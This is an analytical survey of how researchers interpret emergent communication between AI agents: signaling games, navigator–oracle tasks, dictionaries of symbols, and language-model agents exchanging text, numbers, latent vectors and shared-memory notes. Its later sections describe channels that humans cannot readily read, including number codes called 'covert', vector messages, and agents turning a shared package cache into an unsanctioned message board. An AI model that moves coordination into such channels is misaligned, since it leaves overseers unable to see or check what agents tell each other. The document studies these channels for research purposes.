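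When messages are long or consist of numbers, researchers often train a classifier on part of the record to recover a fact from the messages, then test it on the rest. Accuracy above chance shows that the messages contain information about the fact, but not that the receiver extracts it. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss a complicated code.

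### An oracle and a navigator

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) combined classifiers and tables with tests that changed what the agents received. A navigator moves through a simulated building and has to find coloured cylinders in a given order. It sees only what is in front of it and knows the colour of its current goal. An oracle cannot move but has a map showing every goal and the navigator's position and heading. At each step the two agents exchange two rounds of messages, and the navigator then moves forward, turns, or declares that it has found the goal. A false declaration ends the episode.

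With three goals per episode, navigators without an oracle found 26 per cent of the goals. Navigators that received random messages found 24 or 28 per cent, depending on the type of channel, and those that received learned messages found 63 or 70 per cent. A single agent that had the map itself also found 70 per cent.

On one type of channel, each message was a pair of unrestricted numbers. A classifier correctly identified the navigator's target colour, out of eight, from the navigator's first message in 69.7 per cent of cases. It identified the goal's range of angle, out of four, from the oracle's second message in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

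On the other channel, each message divided a total weight of 1 between two "words". Patel and colleagues sorted these messages into three symbols by the weight on the first word, then trained classifiers to predict the symbol from the fact. For the navigator's goal colour, accuracy was almost 100 per cent. But the oracle could not identify the colour from the symbol alone, because the navigator sent one symbol for red, white and black, and another for the remaining five colours. If all colours are equally common, the symbol conveys about 0.95 of the 3 bits needed to identify the colour, and a guess based on it would be right one time in four. The classifiers' accuracy shows how strictly the sender follows a rule. Measuring how much a receiver could learn requires predicting the fact from the symbol.

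The oracle's symbols tracked where the goal was relative to the navigator, and a classifier that knew this position predicted the symbol with about 89 per cent accuracy. The navigator's actions varied with the symbol it received:

| Weight on the first word | Usual position of the goal | Forward | Turn left | Turn right | "Found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Behind, out of view | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
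| 0.2 to 0.8 | Close, in front | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.8 | Farther ahead | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

Patel and colleagues read this as evidence that the messages influence the navigator. The pattern mostly makes sense, since the navigator goes forward most often when the goal is far ahead and never declares the goal found in that case. But it declares a goal found more often after the symbol for "behind" than after the one for "close, in front", so these labels are only rough. The table is also weak evidence that the messages influence the navigator, because a navigator that sees a distant goal would walk towards it without any message.

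Their next two tests looked at what the navigator does when it can see the goal. In the first, the oracle sent random messages whenever the goal was in view, and overall performance did not change. In the second, the researchers added a false goal to the building but not to the oracle's map, and the share of goals found dropped to 29 per cent. They conclude that the navigator ignores the oracle once it can see the goal. The unchanged performance shows only that the navigator did not need the messages then, and some individual steps may still have changed. But the false goal makes their conclusion more convincing, since the navigator evidently acted on its own view even when the oracle had better information.

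The distribution of messages stayed the same when the goal was in view, so only the navigator's response changed. A message's effect therefore depends on what the receiver can see, and no table of messages against goal positions would show this.

The oracle's symbols describe the area in front of the navigator in more detail than the area behind it. This is puzzling, because the navigator is most likely to see the goal for itself when the goal is in front. This may be because a goal straight ahead can be in the next room, hidden by a wall, and the navigator then needs the oracle's description.

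### Automatic rules and dictionaries

Tables and classifiers take a lot of manual work, and the researcher has to guess which parts of a message matter. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate the search in four steps:

1. Group the messages by one attribute of the picture the speaker saw, such as the shape of an object.
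2. Within each group, find the positions in the message that always hold the same token.
3. If several positions vary together from group to group, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that hold the same token in every group.

They applied this to speakers that described pictures of two shapes. With one way of processing the pictures, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three were 10-10-10 when the two shapes were different but both filled in, and started with 12-10 when the shapes were hollow squares or crosses. None of the rules involved the arrangement of the shapes, so these speakers apparently did not report it.

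Such rules predict the message from the picture, but a reader cannot simply reverse them to identify the picture from the message. For example, 10 appeared in the second of the three positions for hollow squares and crosses, but also for two filled circles. The rules also do not show how well listeners understood the messages. In these games, listeners picked the right picture only 24 to 36 per cent of the time, and the speakers with the most rules were not the best understood. With photographs, listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time, although pictures with similar attributes did not get similar messages. The listeners may have relied on features that the researchers' attributes did not cover.

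*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) uses mutual information to build a list of message parts and their meanings. The algorithm finds the part and the meaning whose occurrences are most closely related, records the pair, removes it from the messages and starts again. In one emergent language, it translated "7, 7" as "not blue" and "6, 12, 6, 12" as "green or yellow". Unlike a search for constant positions, the algorithm tolerates exceptions. Boldt and Mortensen point out that they have only a record of messages and no access to the agents that use them, so their "meaning" is statistical, and it can be wrong. In their tests on English photo captions, most entries were sensible, such as "cat" for a cat, but among the weaker ones "sink" came out as "toothbrush" because the two tend to appear in the same pictures.

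To find out whether the receiver agrees with such a dictionary, one can use it to write messages. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, did this with a game in which the sender sees five neighbouring places in a long sequence of numbers, with one number hidden. The receiver sees the whole sequence and has to pick the hidden number from a short list. Trained pairs succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time. The researchers built a dictionary from how often messages and numbers occurred together, composed new messages with it and sent them to the receiver:

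| Messages written from the dictionary | Receiver's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole messages for a place, such as "at the beginning" | 90% |
| Whole messages for a number and its place | 36% |
| A part for the number only | 22% |
| A part for the number and a part for its place | 30% |
| Guessing | 20% |

Because the researchers choose the message, this method tests both what a message correlates with and what the receiver takes from it. The 90 per cent is impressive, but those entries cover only about 1 per cent of the agents' messages. For the rest, the dictionary lacks most of what the receiver understood. For the last kind of message, results varied widely between pairs, and the best score was 78 per cent. Lipinski and colleagues suspect that many parts depend on context, as in English, where one can pilot a plane but not a car.

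The receiver may also divide messages differently from the sender, so a table of the sender's messages may show two words that the receiver treats as one. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) gives the example of a receiver that has learned to respond to "dress" together with "red". The sender then replaces "red" with "rouge", which the receiver does not know. A receiver that understood the words separately would still know that the message concerned a dress, but in the standard model the whole message becomes uninformative because the receiver learned each combination as a single unit.

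### How visible behaviour misleads

Suppose the navigator receives "farther ahead" and walks forward to a cylinder in plain sight. The message contained only what the navigator could already see, so the record doesn't show whether the navigator followed it.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a message because it seems unrelated to anything. In the exclusive-or code, for example, the reader can't learn anything about the target from the symbol without also knowing which way the scout walked.

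The meaning of a message can also depend on earlier messages. In episodes with two goals, Patel and colleagues found that the oracle's symbol depended on what the navigator had told it. When one goal was red and the other blue, the oracle could tell from the navigator's message which goal was current. When the goals were blue and green, the navigator sent the same symbol for both, so the oracle could not tell. A classifier given the position of the current goal predicted the oracle's symbol with 84 per cent accuracy in the first case and 76 per cent in the second. To interpret the oracle's reply, one therefore needs to know the colours of the goals and the navigator's preceding message.

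Finally, a message can be informative but have no use, like the symbols that Lowe and colleagues' agents sent. The navigator's second message to the oracle is a clearer case, because the oracle uses it only to update an internal estimate that the program then discards. The message therefore cannot affect anything the agents do, even though a classifier might well recover the goal's colour from it.

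### Success without a shared reading

Two agents may use a message differently even if it affects the receiver and leads to the right action. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied agents in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action. Both agents learn whether they succeeded, but the sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the light. They alternate roles.

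Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Two agents can then succeed every time with these habits:

| | Sends on red | Sends on green | Does on hearing A | Does on hearing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | Close | Open |
| Agent 2 | B | A | Open | Close |

When agent 1 sees red, it sends A and agent 2 correctly opens the switch. But if agent 1 heard A, it would close the switch. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding, because the receiver acts correctly even though the sender would have responded differently to the same signal.

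Over 1,000 runs, pairs reached the maximum reward of 1.00, but their agreement on how to interpret signals averaged only 0.48. In about 40 per cent of runs, the sender and receiver almost never agreed on what to do in response to a signal. When a third agent joined, the average reward settled at only 0.80. Runs in which the sender and receiver interpreted signals the same way recovered fully, so the loss came from the other runs.

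A little algebra shows why. Let sᵢ be the code agent i uses as a sender and rᵢ the code it uses as a receiver. Two agents succeed if s₁ = r₂ and s₂ = r₁, which allows s₁ and r₁ to differ. If three agents all talk to each other, success requires

s₁ = r₂ = r₃, s₂ = r₁ = r₃ and s₃ = r₁ = r₂,

so all six codes must be the same. An agent that joins a mismatched pair hears A for red from one partner and A for green from the other, and its policy takes no account of who is speaking.

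The experiments fit this reasoning. Three agents that all interacted from the start reached a reward of 0.99, with the sender and receiver almost always reading messages the same way, and stayed at 0.99 after a fourth joined. In another group of three, two of the agents could not interact with each other at first. This group also reached 0.99, but the sender's and receiver's readings matched only half the time, and its reward dropped to 0.71 after the researchers let those two agents interact.

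Each direction of the conversation has a code that works, much like the role-specific codes that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, so "misunderstanding" is perhaps too strong a word. But a researcher who saw agent 1 send A on red would be mistaken to assume that agent 1 would also understand A as red.

### A code for one partner

In the runs with a shared reading, agents could teach their code to a newcomer. Without such training, a code may be useless even to an agent with the same design and the same task. Wu and Xiao tested this with pairs of agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, and at every step it had to take one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's.

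Messages raised accuracy on the partner's state from 0.333, which is chance, to 0.911, a gain of 0.578. Accuracy on an agent's own state was 0.975 with or without them. The paper reports an overall gain of 0.288, about half as large, because it averages the two actions and messages improved only the one that depended on the partner's state. A researcher who measured only accuracy on an agent's own state would conclude that the channel was useless.

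Wu and Xiao then paired senders and receivers across ten separate training runs. When a receiver was with its own partner, a message raised its probability of acting correctly on the partner's state at the first opportunity from 0.334 to 0.803. Across the 90 pairings of agents from different runs, the average benefit of messages was 0.001, and messages did harm in 51 of the pairings. No two runs assigned symbols to states in the same way.

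The codes in some combinations matched by luck, which the average doesn't show. Combinations whose codes matched better at the first step tended to benefit more over the whole episode (a correlation of 0.71).

The messages of a separately trained sender are no less informative about its state. A classifier trained on that sender's record could decode them easily, so a classifier's success is weak evidence about whether anyone else can understand the code.

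### What a message says and what it does

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, set out two views of what a message means. On one view, its meaning is what it says about the world, which they write as

p(x | m, o),

the probability of each situation x the speaker might be in, given the message m and what the listener observes, o. On the other, its meaning is its effect on the listener, p(a | m, o), where a is the listener's action.

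The views can lead to opposite translations. In one of their examples, a speaker names one of three shapes, and the listener has to pull one of two levers, depending on whether that shape is large or small. The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The target is a large hexagon. The other shape with many sides is small, and the one with few sides is large. Translated by content, "hexagon" should become "many", which is true but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Translated by effect, it should become "few", which is false but makes the listener pull the right lever.

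Andreas and colleagues chose to translate by content, because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what agents were telling each other. They also proved that this choice limits the loss in performance. If a translation changes the listener's beliefs by at most D on average (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats), a listener that acts sensibly on its beliefs loses at most √(2D) in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With D = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. For the hexagon, D is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

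The researchers tested their method on a game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection. They gave translated agent messages to a model of a human listener, which had to identify which of two situations the speaker was in. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when the researchers instead translated each message as the phrase people most often used in similar situations. With untranslated human messages, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Choosing translations by content therefore helped, but the translations still lost much of the meaning.

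A weakness of the content view is that it can assign a clear meaning to a message that nobody reads. Andreas and colleagues calculate p(x | m, o) from the speaker's habits, so it describes what an ideal listener would conclude. The real listener may conclude something else or ignore the message.

The effect view avoids that problem but confuses a message's meaning with the listener's task. In Wu and Xiao's game, the correct action is the remainder when s + c + t is divided by 3, where s is the partner's state, c is a number that only the listener sees and t is the time step. If the message says that s is 2, the listener should take action 0, 1 or 2 depending on c and t, but it would be strange to say that the message has three meanings. When the researchers gave agents values of c that were absent from training, the listener's internal state still contained the partner's state, but its actions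 were close to random. The information had arrived, even though the listener could no longer act on it correctly.

Content is the better basis for a translation because it stays the same when the receiver's task changes. But to call it the meaning of a message *between two agents*, we need evidence that the message affects the receiver in at least some situations. The oracle's "farther ahead" passes this test only if it helps the navigator when the goal is hidden. Its lack of effect when the goal is in view does not count against the translation.

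### What a dictionary entry would need

An entry such as "A: left" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to predict how agents will use A. A fuller entry would specify:

- the sender and receiver, their roles, and whether they trained together;
- the form of the message, including its position in a longer exchange and whether silence or length matters;
- the situation, meaning what the receiver can see and remember, what the sender is doing, and what either has already said;
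- the content, as the probability of each relevant fact with the message and without it;
- the effect, as the change in the receiver's action probabilities when only this message changes.

For the oracle's third symbol, the published results would fill in such an entry only partly:

| Part of the entry | Weight above 0.8 on the first word |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Oracle to navigator, trained together |
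| Place in the exchange | Second round, after the navigator has indicated a group of colours |
| Content | The goal is probably farther ahead |
| Effect with the goal in view | Random messages do not reduce performance |
| Effect with the goal hidden | Unknown for this symbol alone |
| Effect on other navigators | Unknown |

To fill in the fifth row, a researcher could wait until the goal is behind a wall, replace this symbol with each of the other two, and record how the navigator's next actions change. For the last row, they could repeat the test with navigators from other training runs.

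## Messages and actions among language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far began training without any code for communicating. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text before it interacts with another agent. A developer makes it an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out some of what it writes as commands, such as running a search or changing a file. The same distinction between explicit and implicit communication can still apply. A note sent with a messaging tool passes through a message channel, and an edit to a shared program is an environment action, but both are now easier to misread.

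Signaling and listening need testing when agents write in English, just as they do when agents use symbols. A reader can understand "the target is on the left" without a table of symbols, but a scout may write it regardless of where the target is, and the follower may ignore it.

Shared pretraining can also lead agents to act alike without communicating. Two copies of a model that cannot contact each other may pick the same room because the wording of the task makes it seem the obvious choice. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs how agents coordinated by leaving marks on a public wiki, lists similar behaviour by copies of one model as a competing explanation.

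An agent that edits a shared file advances its task and also leaves information for other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts shared documents, code repositories and task queues as ways for language models to communicate through their environment. Suppose one agent fixes a bug in a shared program, and a second agent's tests then pass. The second agent may have read the new code and built on it, or it may never have opened the file. To find out, a researcher could run the tests on the new version but show the second agent the old one.

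*Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) defines a trace as any visible change to a shared medium that could affect a later observation. If the medium is in state m and an agent takes action a, the new state is U(m, a), and agent i observes Oᵢ(U(m, a)). The bug fix is a trace in this sense even if nobody looks at it, so finding a trace does not show that any agent is listening.

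### One receiver, with and without a message

The simplest way to find out what a readable message does is to run the same receiver with and without it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this on several benchmarks in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*. A larger model saw the broad context of a task, such as a code repository and earlier errors. It wrote a message of up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) to a smaller model with a limited view, which then chose one action. The action counted as correct if both its type, such as "edit", and its target, such as a particular file, matched an accepted answer.

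| Benchmark | No message | Sender's message | Sender's full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding and repairing code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 75.0% | 100% |

The net change in success understates the message's influence. In a larger set of 2,390 ContextBench steps, the message turned a wrong choice into a right one 499 times and a right one into a wrong one 90 times. On BFCL, it corrected one choice and changed 24 from right to wrong. A researcher who measured listening by the gain in success would get a negative number on BFCL, even though the receiver was clearly listening.

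In one ContextBench case, a program crashed when it deleted certain records. Without a message, the receiver chose to edit a plausible but wrong file. When the sender named the file that handles deletion, the receiver switched to it. In a ToolSandbox case, a user asked for the current temperature. Without a message, the receiver chose the weather tool, which the benchmark accepted as correct. The sender pointed out that an earlier step had already called this tool and recommended reading the messages for the result, and the receiver did that instead. The message overrode the receiver's choice, but it is less clear whether it did harm, because reading the result of an earlier call is sensible even though the benchmark did not accept it at that step.

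Xie and colleagues also varied how much of the same message the receivers saw. On 20 difficult ToolSandbox steps, three OpenAI models averaged 88 per cent correct when they saw at most four tokens and 25 per cent when they saw up to 128. The same change raised accuracy from 57 to 70 per cent on 20 ContextBench steps, so length alone is unlikely to explain the fall on ToolSandbox. They favoured steps on which the sender had gone wrong, which makes the fall larger than it would usually be.

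The effect also depended on which model wrote the message. When the receiver's own model wrote it, accuracy was slightly higher than with no message on ToolSandbox (91.7 per cent) but lower on ContextBench (56.5 per cent).

The title of the paper by Xie and colleagues refers to messages that preserve everything in the sender's context that bears on the right action. They prove that a limited receiver may still be unable to use such a message. Suppose the context contains a number from 0 to 5, the right action is "left" for 0, 1 and 2 and "right" for 3, 4 and 5, and the receiver can only check whether a number exceeds some cut-off. If the receiver gets the original number, it can always choose correctly. But suppose the sender recodes 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 2 and 4, and 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 3 and 5. This loses no information, but no cut-off separates the even numbers from the odd ones, so the receiver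 chooses correctly in at most four of the six cases. As the range of numbers grows, its accuracy approaches one half.

The effect was milder with real receivers. Replacing plain field names and action words with indirect labels lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on τ-bench and 6 points on ContextBench, and made no difference on BFCL.

Receivers also responded differently to identical messages. On ContextBench, the model GLM-5 chose the right file in 74 per cent of cases, but both the right file and the right action in only 38 per cent. In one case, it chose to read the file named in the message, saying that it needed to examine the code before fixing it, while the accepted action was to edit. It had evidently understood the message, so the score does not distinguish a failure to understand from a more cautious way of working.

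### Numbers as messages

Language models can also exchange messages that humans cannot read directly. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, first tried this with GPT-4o alone. Later that year, Buscemi and colleagues published a larger study under the same main title, which covered 26,880 games and added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. All four are older models, and each played only against a copy of itself.

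The agents played four games in which each player either cooperates or defects. In Harmony, cooperating always pays best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always does, although both players would gain if both cooperated. In Stag Hunt, cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too, and in Snowdrift each player would rather leave the work to the other. The prompt made each agent either cooperative or selfish, without telling its partner which. Pairs played a single round or ten rounds under one of these conditions:

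- no messages;
- free text in English;
- ten numbers that the model chose after an instruction to send a message;
- ten numbers that the model produced after an instruction to output a random sequence, with no mention of communication;
- ten random numbers from an ordinary computer program, which the agents saw as the exchanged messages.

The numbers were decimal in some games and hexadecimal in others. The second agent saw the first agent's message before writing its own, and both saw the whole exchange before acting. The first study calls the chosen numbers "covert" and the coordination implicit, but the numbers pass through a message channel, so this is explicit communication by the channel criterion.

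Messages changed how often agents cooperated, but in no consistent direction. These are some of the larger differences in single-round games, where 1 means that both agents always cooperated:

| Model | Game and pair | Cooperation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stag Hunt, mixed | 0.35 with English | 0.52 without messages |
| GPT-4o | Prisoner's Dilemma, both selfish | 0.14 with English | 0.00 without messages |
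| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma, both selfish | 0.02 with English | 0.53 with chosen decimal numbers |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prisoner's Dilemma, both selfish | 0.33 with English | 0.74 in all other conditions |
| Mistral Large | Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative | 0.59 with the program's random numbers | 0.95 in all other conditions |

Playing longer did not make the models more alike. In the last of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation in mixed GPT-4o pairs was 0.53 with English and 0.19 with numbers. In selfish DeepSeek pairs, it was 0.18 with English and 0.96 with numbers.

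The last row of the table shows why the random numbers are necessary. They contained no information, yet Mistral's agents cooperated much less after seeing them. If the study had compared only chosen numbers with silence, the effect of merely having numbers in the prompt could have been mistaken for an effect of communication.

Buscemi and colleagues tested whether message content mattered by calculating the mutual information between the most frequent number in a received message and the receiver's choice. They did this separately for each combination of model, game, pair and number format, and compared the result with that for shuffled messages. In single-round games, numbers chosen as messages showed a significant relationship in 21 of 60 combinations, and the models' own "random" numbers did in 23 of 57. Chance alone would give about three in each case. The program's random numbers showed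 a significant relationship in none of 53 combinations, so the method does not find a relationship in every list of numbers.

Numbers that nobody had asked the models to use as messages did as well as numbers chosen for that purpose, although the first study by Buscemi and colleagues had concluded that numbers matter strategically only when agents produce them in order to coordinate. The study based this conclusion on how closely the pattern of cooperation over ten rounds matched the pattern seen with English conversation. The match was closer with chosen decimal numbers (an average correlation of 0.486) than with either kind of random number, but the correlation was 0.435 with no messages at all.

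The test may also give a positive result when agents ignore each other's messages, because it pools the choices of both agents in a pair, and in mixed pairs the two have different personalities. In the most common exchange between GPT-4o agents in Snowdrift, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and cooperated, and the selfish agent replied with ten 5s and defected. In a pooled record, whoever received 5s cooperated and whoever received 3s defected, even if both agents ignored the numbers. Personality would then be a common cause of the messages and the choices. The program's random numbers cannot reveal this problem because they do not depend on personality. Shuffling messages only among agents with the same personality and place in the order would remove it, but the published description of the procedure does not include this restriction.

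Some exchanges are better evidence that agents processed the messages they received. In one game, the first agent sent the numbers 1 to 10 in order, and the second sent them back in reverse before defecting.

Buscemi and colleagues claim only that receivers are sensitive to features of the messages, not that the test establishes a shared meaning. Their examples support this. The decimal numbers the agents chose mostly repeated payoffs from the game, such as 3 for mutual cooperation in Snowdrift. In 18 Stag Hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent 4s and the selfish one sent 3s, but the cooperative agent cooperated in nine of these games and defected in the other nine.

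### Vectors as messages

Agents can also send each other part of their internal state instead of text. A diffusion language model starts with an answer full of blanks, then fills in and revises the whole answer over several passes. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, a small added network compresses the sender's internal state during these passes into four lists of 128 numbers. The receiver takes in these lists while keeping its own text and draft answer.

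The receiver's accuracy on three tasks was as follows:

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | Not tested |
| Looking up a code | 9.8% | 100% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Answering science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

In the lookup task, one agent knows which of ten entries it needs and the other has the table. A receiver that ignored a swapped message and guessed would be right about one time in ten, so a score of zero means the swapped message reliably led the receiver to a wrong answer.

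The strongest evidence that message content steers the receiver comes from replacing one fact on the sender's side while leaving the receiver's input unchanged. The receiver then gave the answer that fitted the new fact every time in the lookup task and in 72.9 per cent of cases in the chain task. Filling the channel with zeros, random values or the receiver's own message left accuracy near chance in the chain task, so activity in the channel alone was not enough.

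On the science questions, scores were 34 points higher with the right messages than with swapped ones. Only 8.2 points of that gap came from right messages raising scores above those with no message. The other 25.8 came from wrong messages lowering them.

The agents also did not develop this way of communicating themselves. The designers trained the added network separately for each task, and in the two larger tasks they trained the vectors to preserve the requested entry, the code or the correct answer option. In the science task, a vector may therefore convey which option the sender favours rather than the fact the sender has read. Initial attempts to reuse a trained channel on a different task brought no detectable benefit.

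### Notes in a shared store

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents an arithmetic task and a store in which it could save values under names of its choice. The agents had no message channel. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and mentioned no other agents, but all four were using the same store.

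Two of the agents each held half of a problem. In one run, the first had to find C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and the second had to find C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838. Both had to report C_A × C_B, and neither could see the other's number. Each looked in the store, found it empty and saved its own result, 34 under "C_B" and 39 under "C_A". When they looked again, each read the other's entry and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326.

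In the control, each agent had a private store and everything else stayed the same. The number of runs in which both agents succeeded fell from 49 out of 50 to none. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, it fell from 47 to none. Using private stores gives a cleaner comparison than removing the store, which would also change the instructions and the available actions.

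Success depended on agents looking at the right moment. When the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read another agent's entry in all 50 runs. Without those words, it did so in 1 of 50 runs. It still looked at the start, when the store was empty. Models also differed in how often they saved an intermediate result, from never to always. In 493 of the 501 runs where another agent's entry became visible, at least one agent read such an entry.

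An agent can also read an entry without using it. In the run described above, the other two agents had unrelated tasks, but both saved their answers as "eighth_term". One saved 52, and the other overwrote it with 77. When the first agent read the entry, it judged 77 incorrect and submitted 52. A count of entries read across agents includes this accident, which happened because two copies of one model chose the same name for similar tasks.

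An entry such as "C_A: 39" changes only what agents later find in the store, so it works much like a message. It is still implicit communication by the channel criterion, because the store was there for the agents' own work. It was probably also a cue, because the agents saved their first results before they had any evidence of other agents, so no reader's response within the run can have shaped what they wrote. The origin of the habit is harder to determine, since people write many of the notes in a model's training text for others to read.

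Agents may also start using such a store deliberately to signal each other. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments noticed that a shared cache of software packages showed which paths other agents had fetched. The agents turned part of the cache into a message board, and investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on it within a week.

### Groups that share only feedback

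In the number-guessing groups that Riedl studied, the ten agents had no shared store either, only the same feedback on their total after each round. Acting alike is a handicap in this task because if all ten raise their guesses after "too low", the total may overshoot, and then all ten lower them again.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. One gave only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona with its own occupation and personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One test asks whether the group's error V predicts its own next value V′ better than the separate guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do:

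S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′).

A positive S suggests that the group as a whole carries information that its members do not carry separately. Riedl tested for this by comparing the results with those from shuffled records of the guesses. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, although the combined result for all groups was highly significant. At best, the test detects a weak tendency across many groups and cannot identify a particular group as coordinated.

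The prompts had a clearer effect on another measure, how much the guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error. After corrections for chance and for trends over time, this measure was about zero with the first two prompts and well above zero with the third, which told agents to think about the others. Personas made agents differ more consistently from one another, and the added instruction increased these differences further. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

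*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the instruction to think about others as steering groups from chaotic to stable behaviour. This could happen with little communication, since every agent receives the instruction and it may only change how each one responds to the same feedback. Stable differences between personas may likewise be fixed roles that the designer assigned. Riedl's own explanation is that agents adjust to the group's total rather than to particular partners.

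An agent's influence on the others varies from round to round. If the target is 500 and the other nine guesses add up to 480, the tenth agent decides the feedback by guessing above or below 20. If they add up to 700 and guesses cannot be negative, its guess cannot change the feedback. A stricter control would give the agents recorded feedback from another group with the same target. They would still share a signal but could no longer influence each other, so any remaining alignment would come from similar agents responding to the same words.
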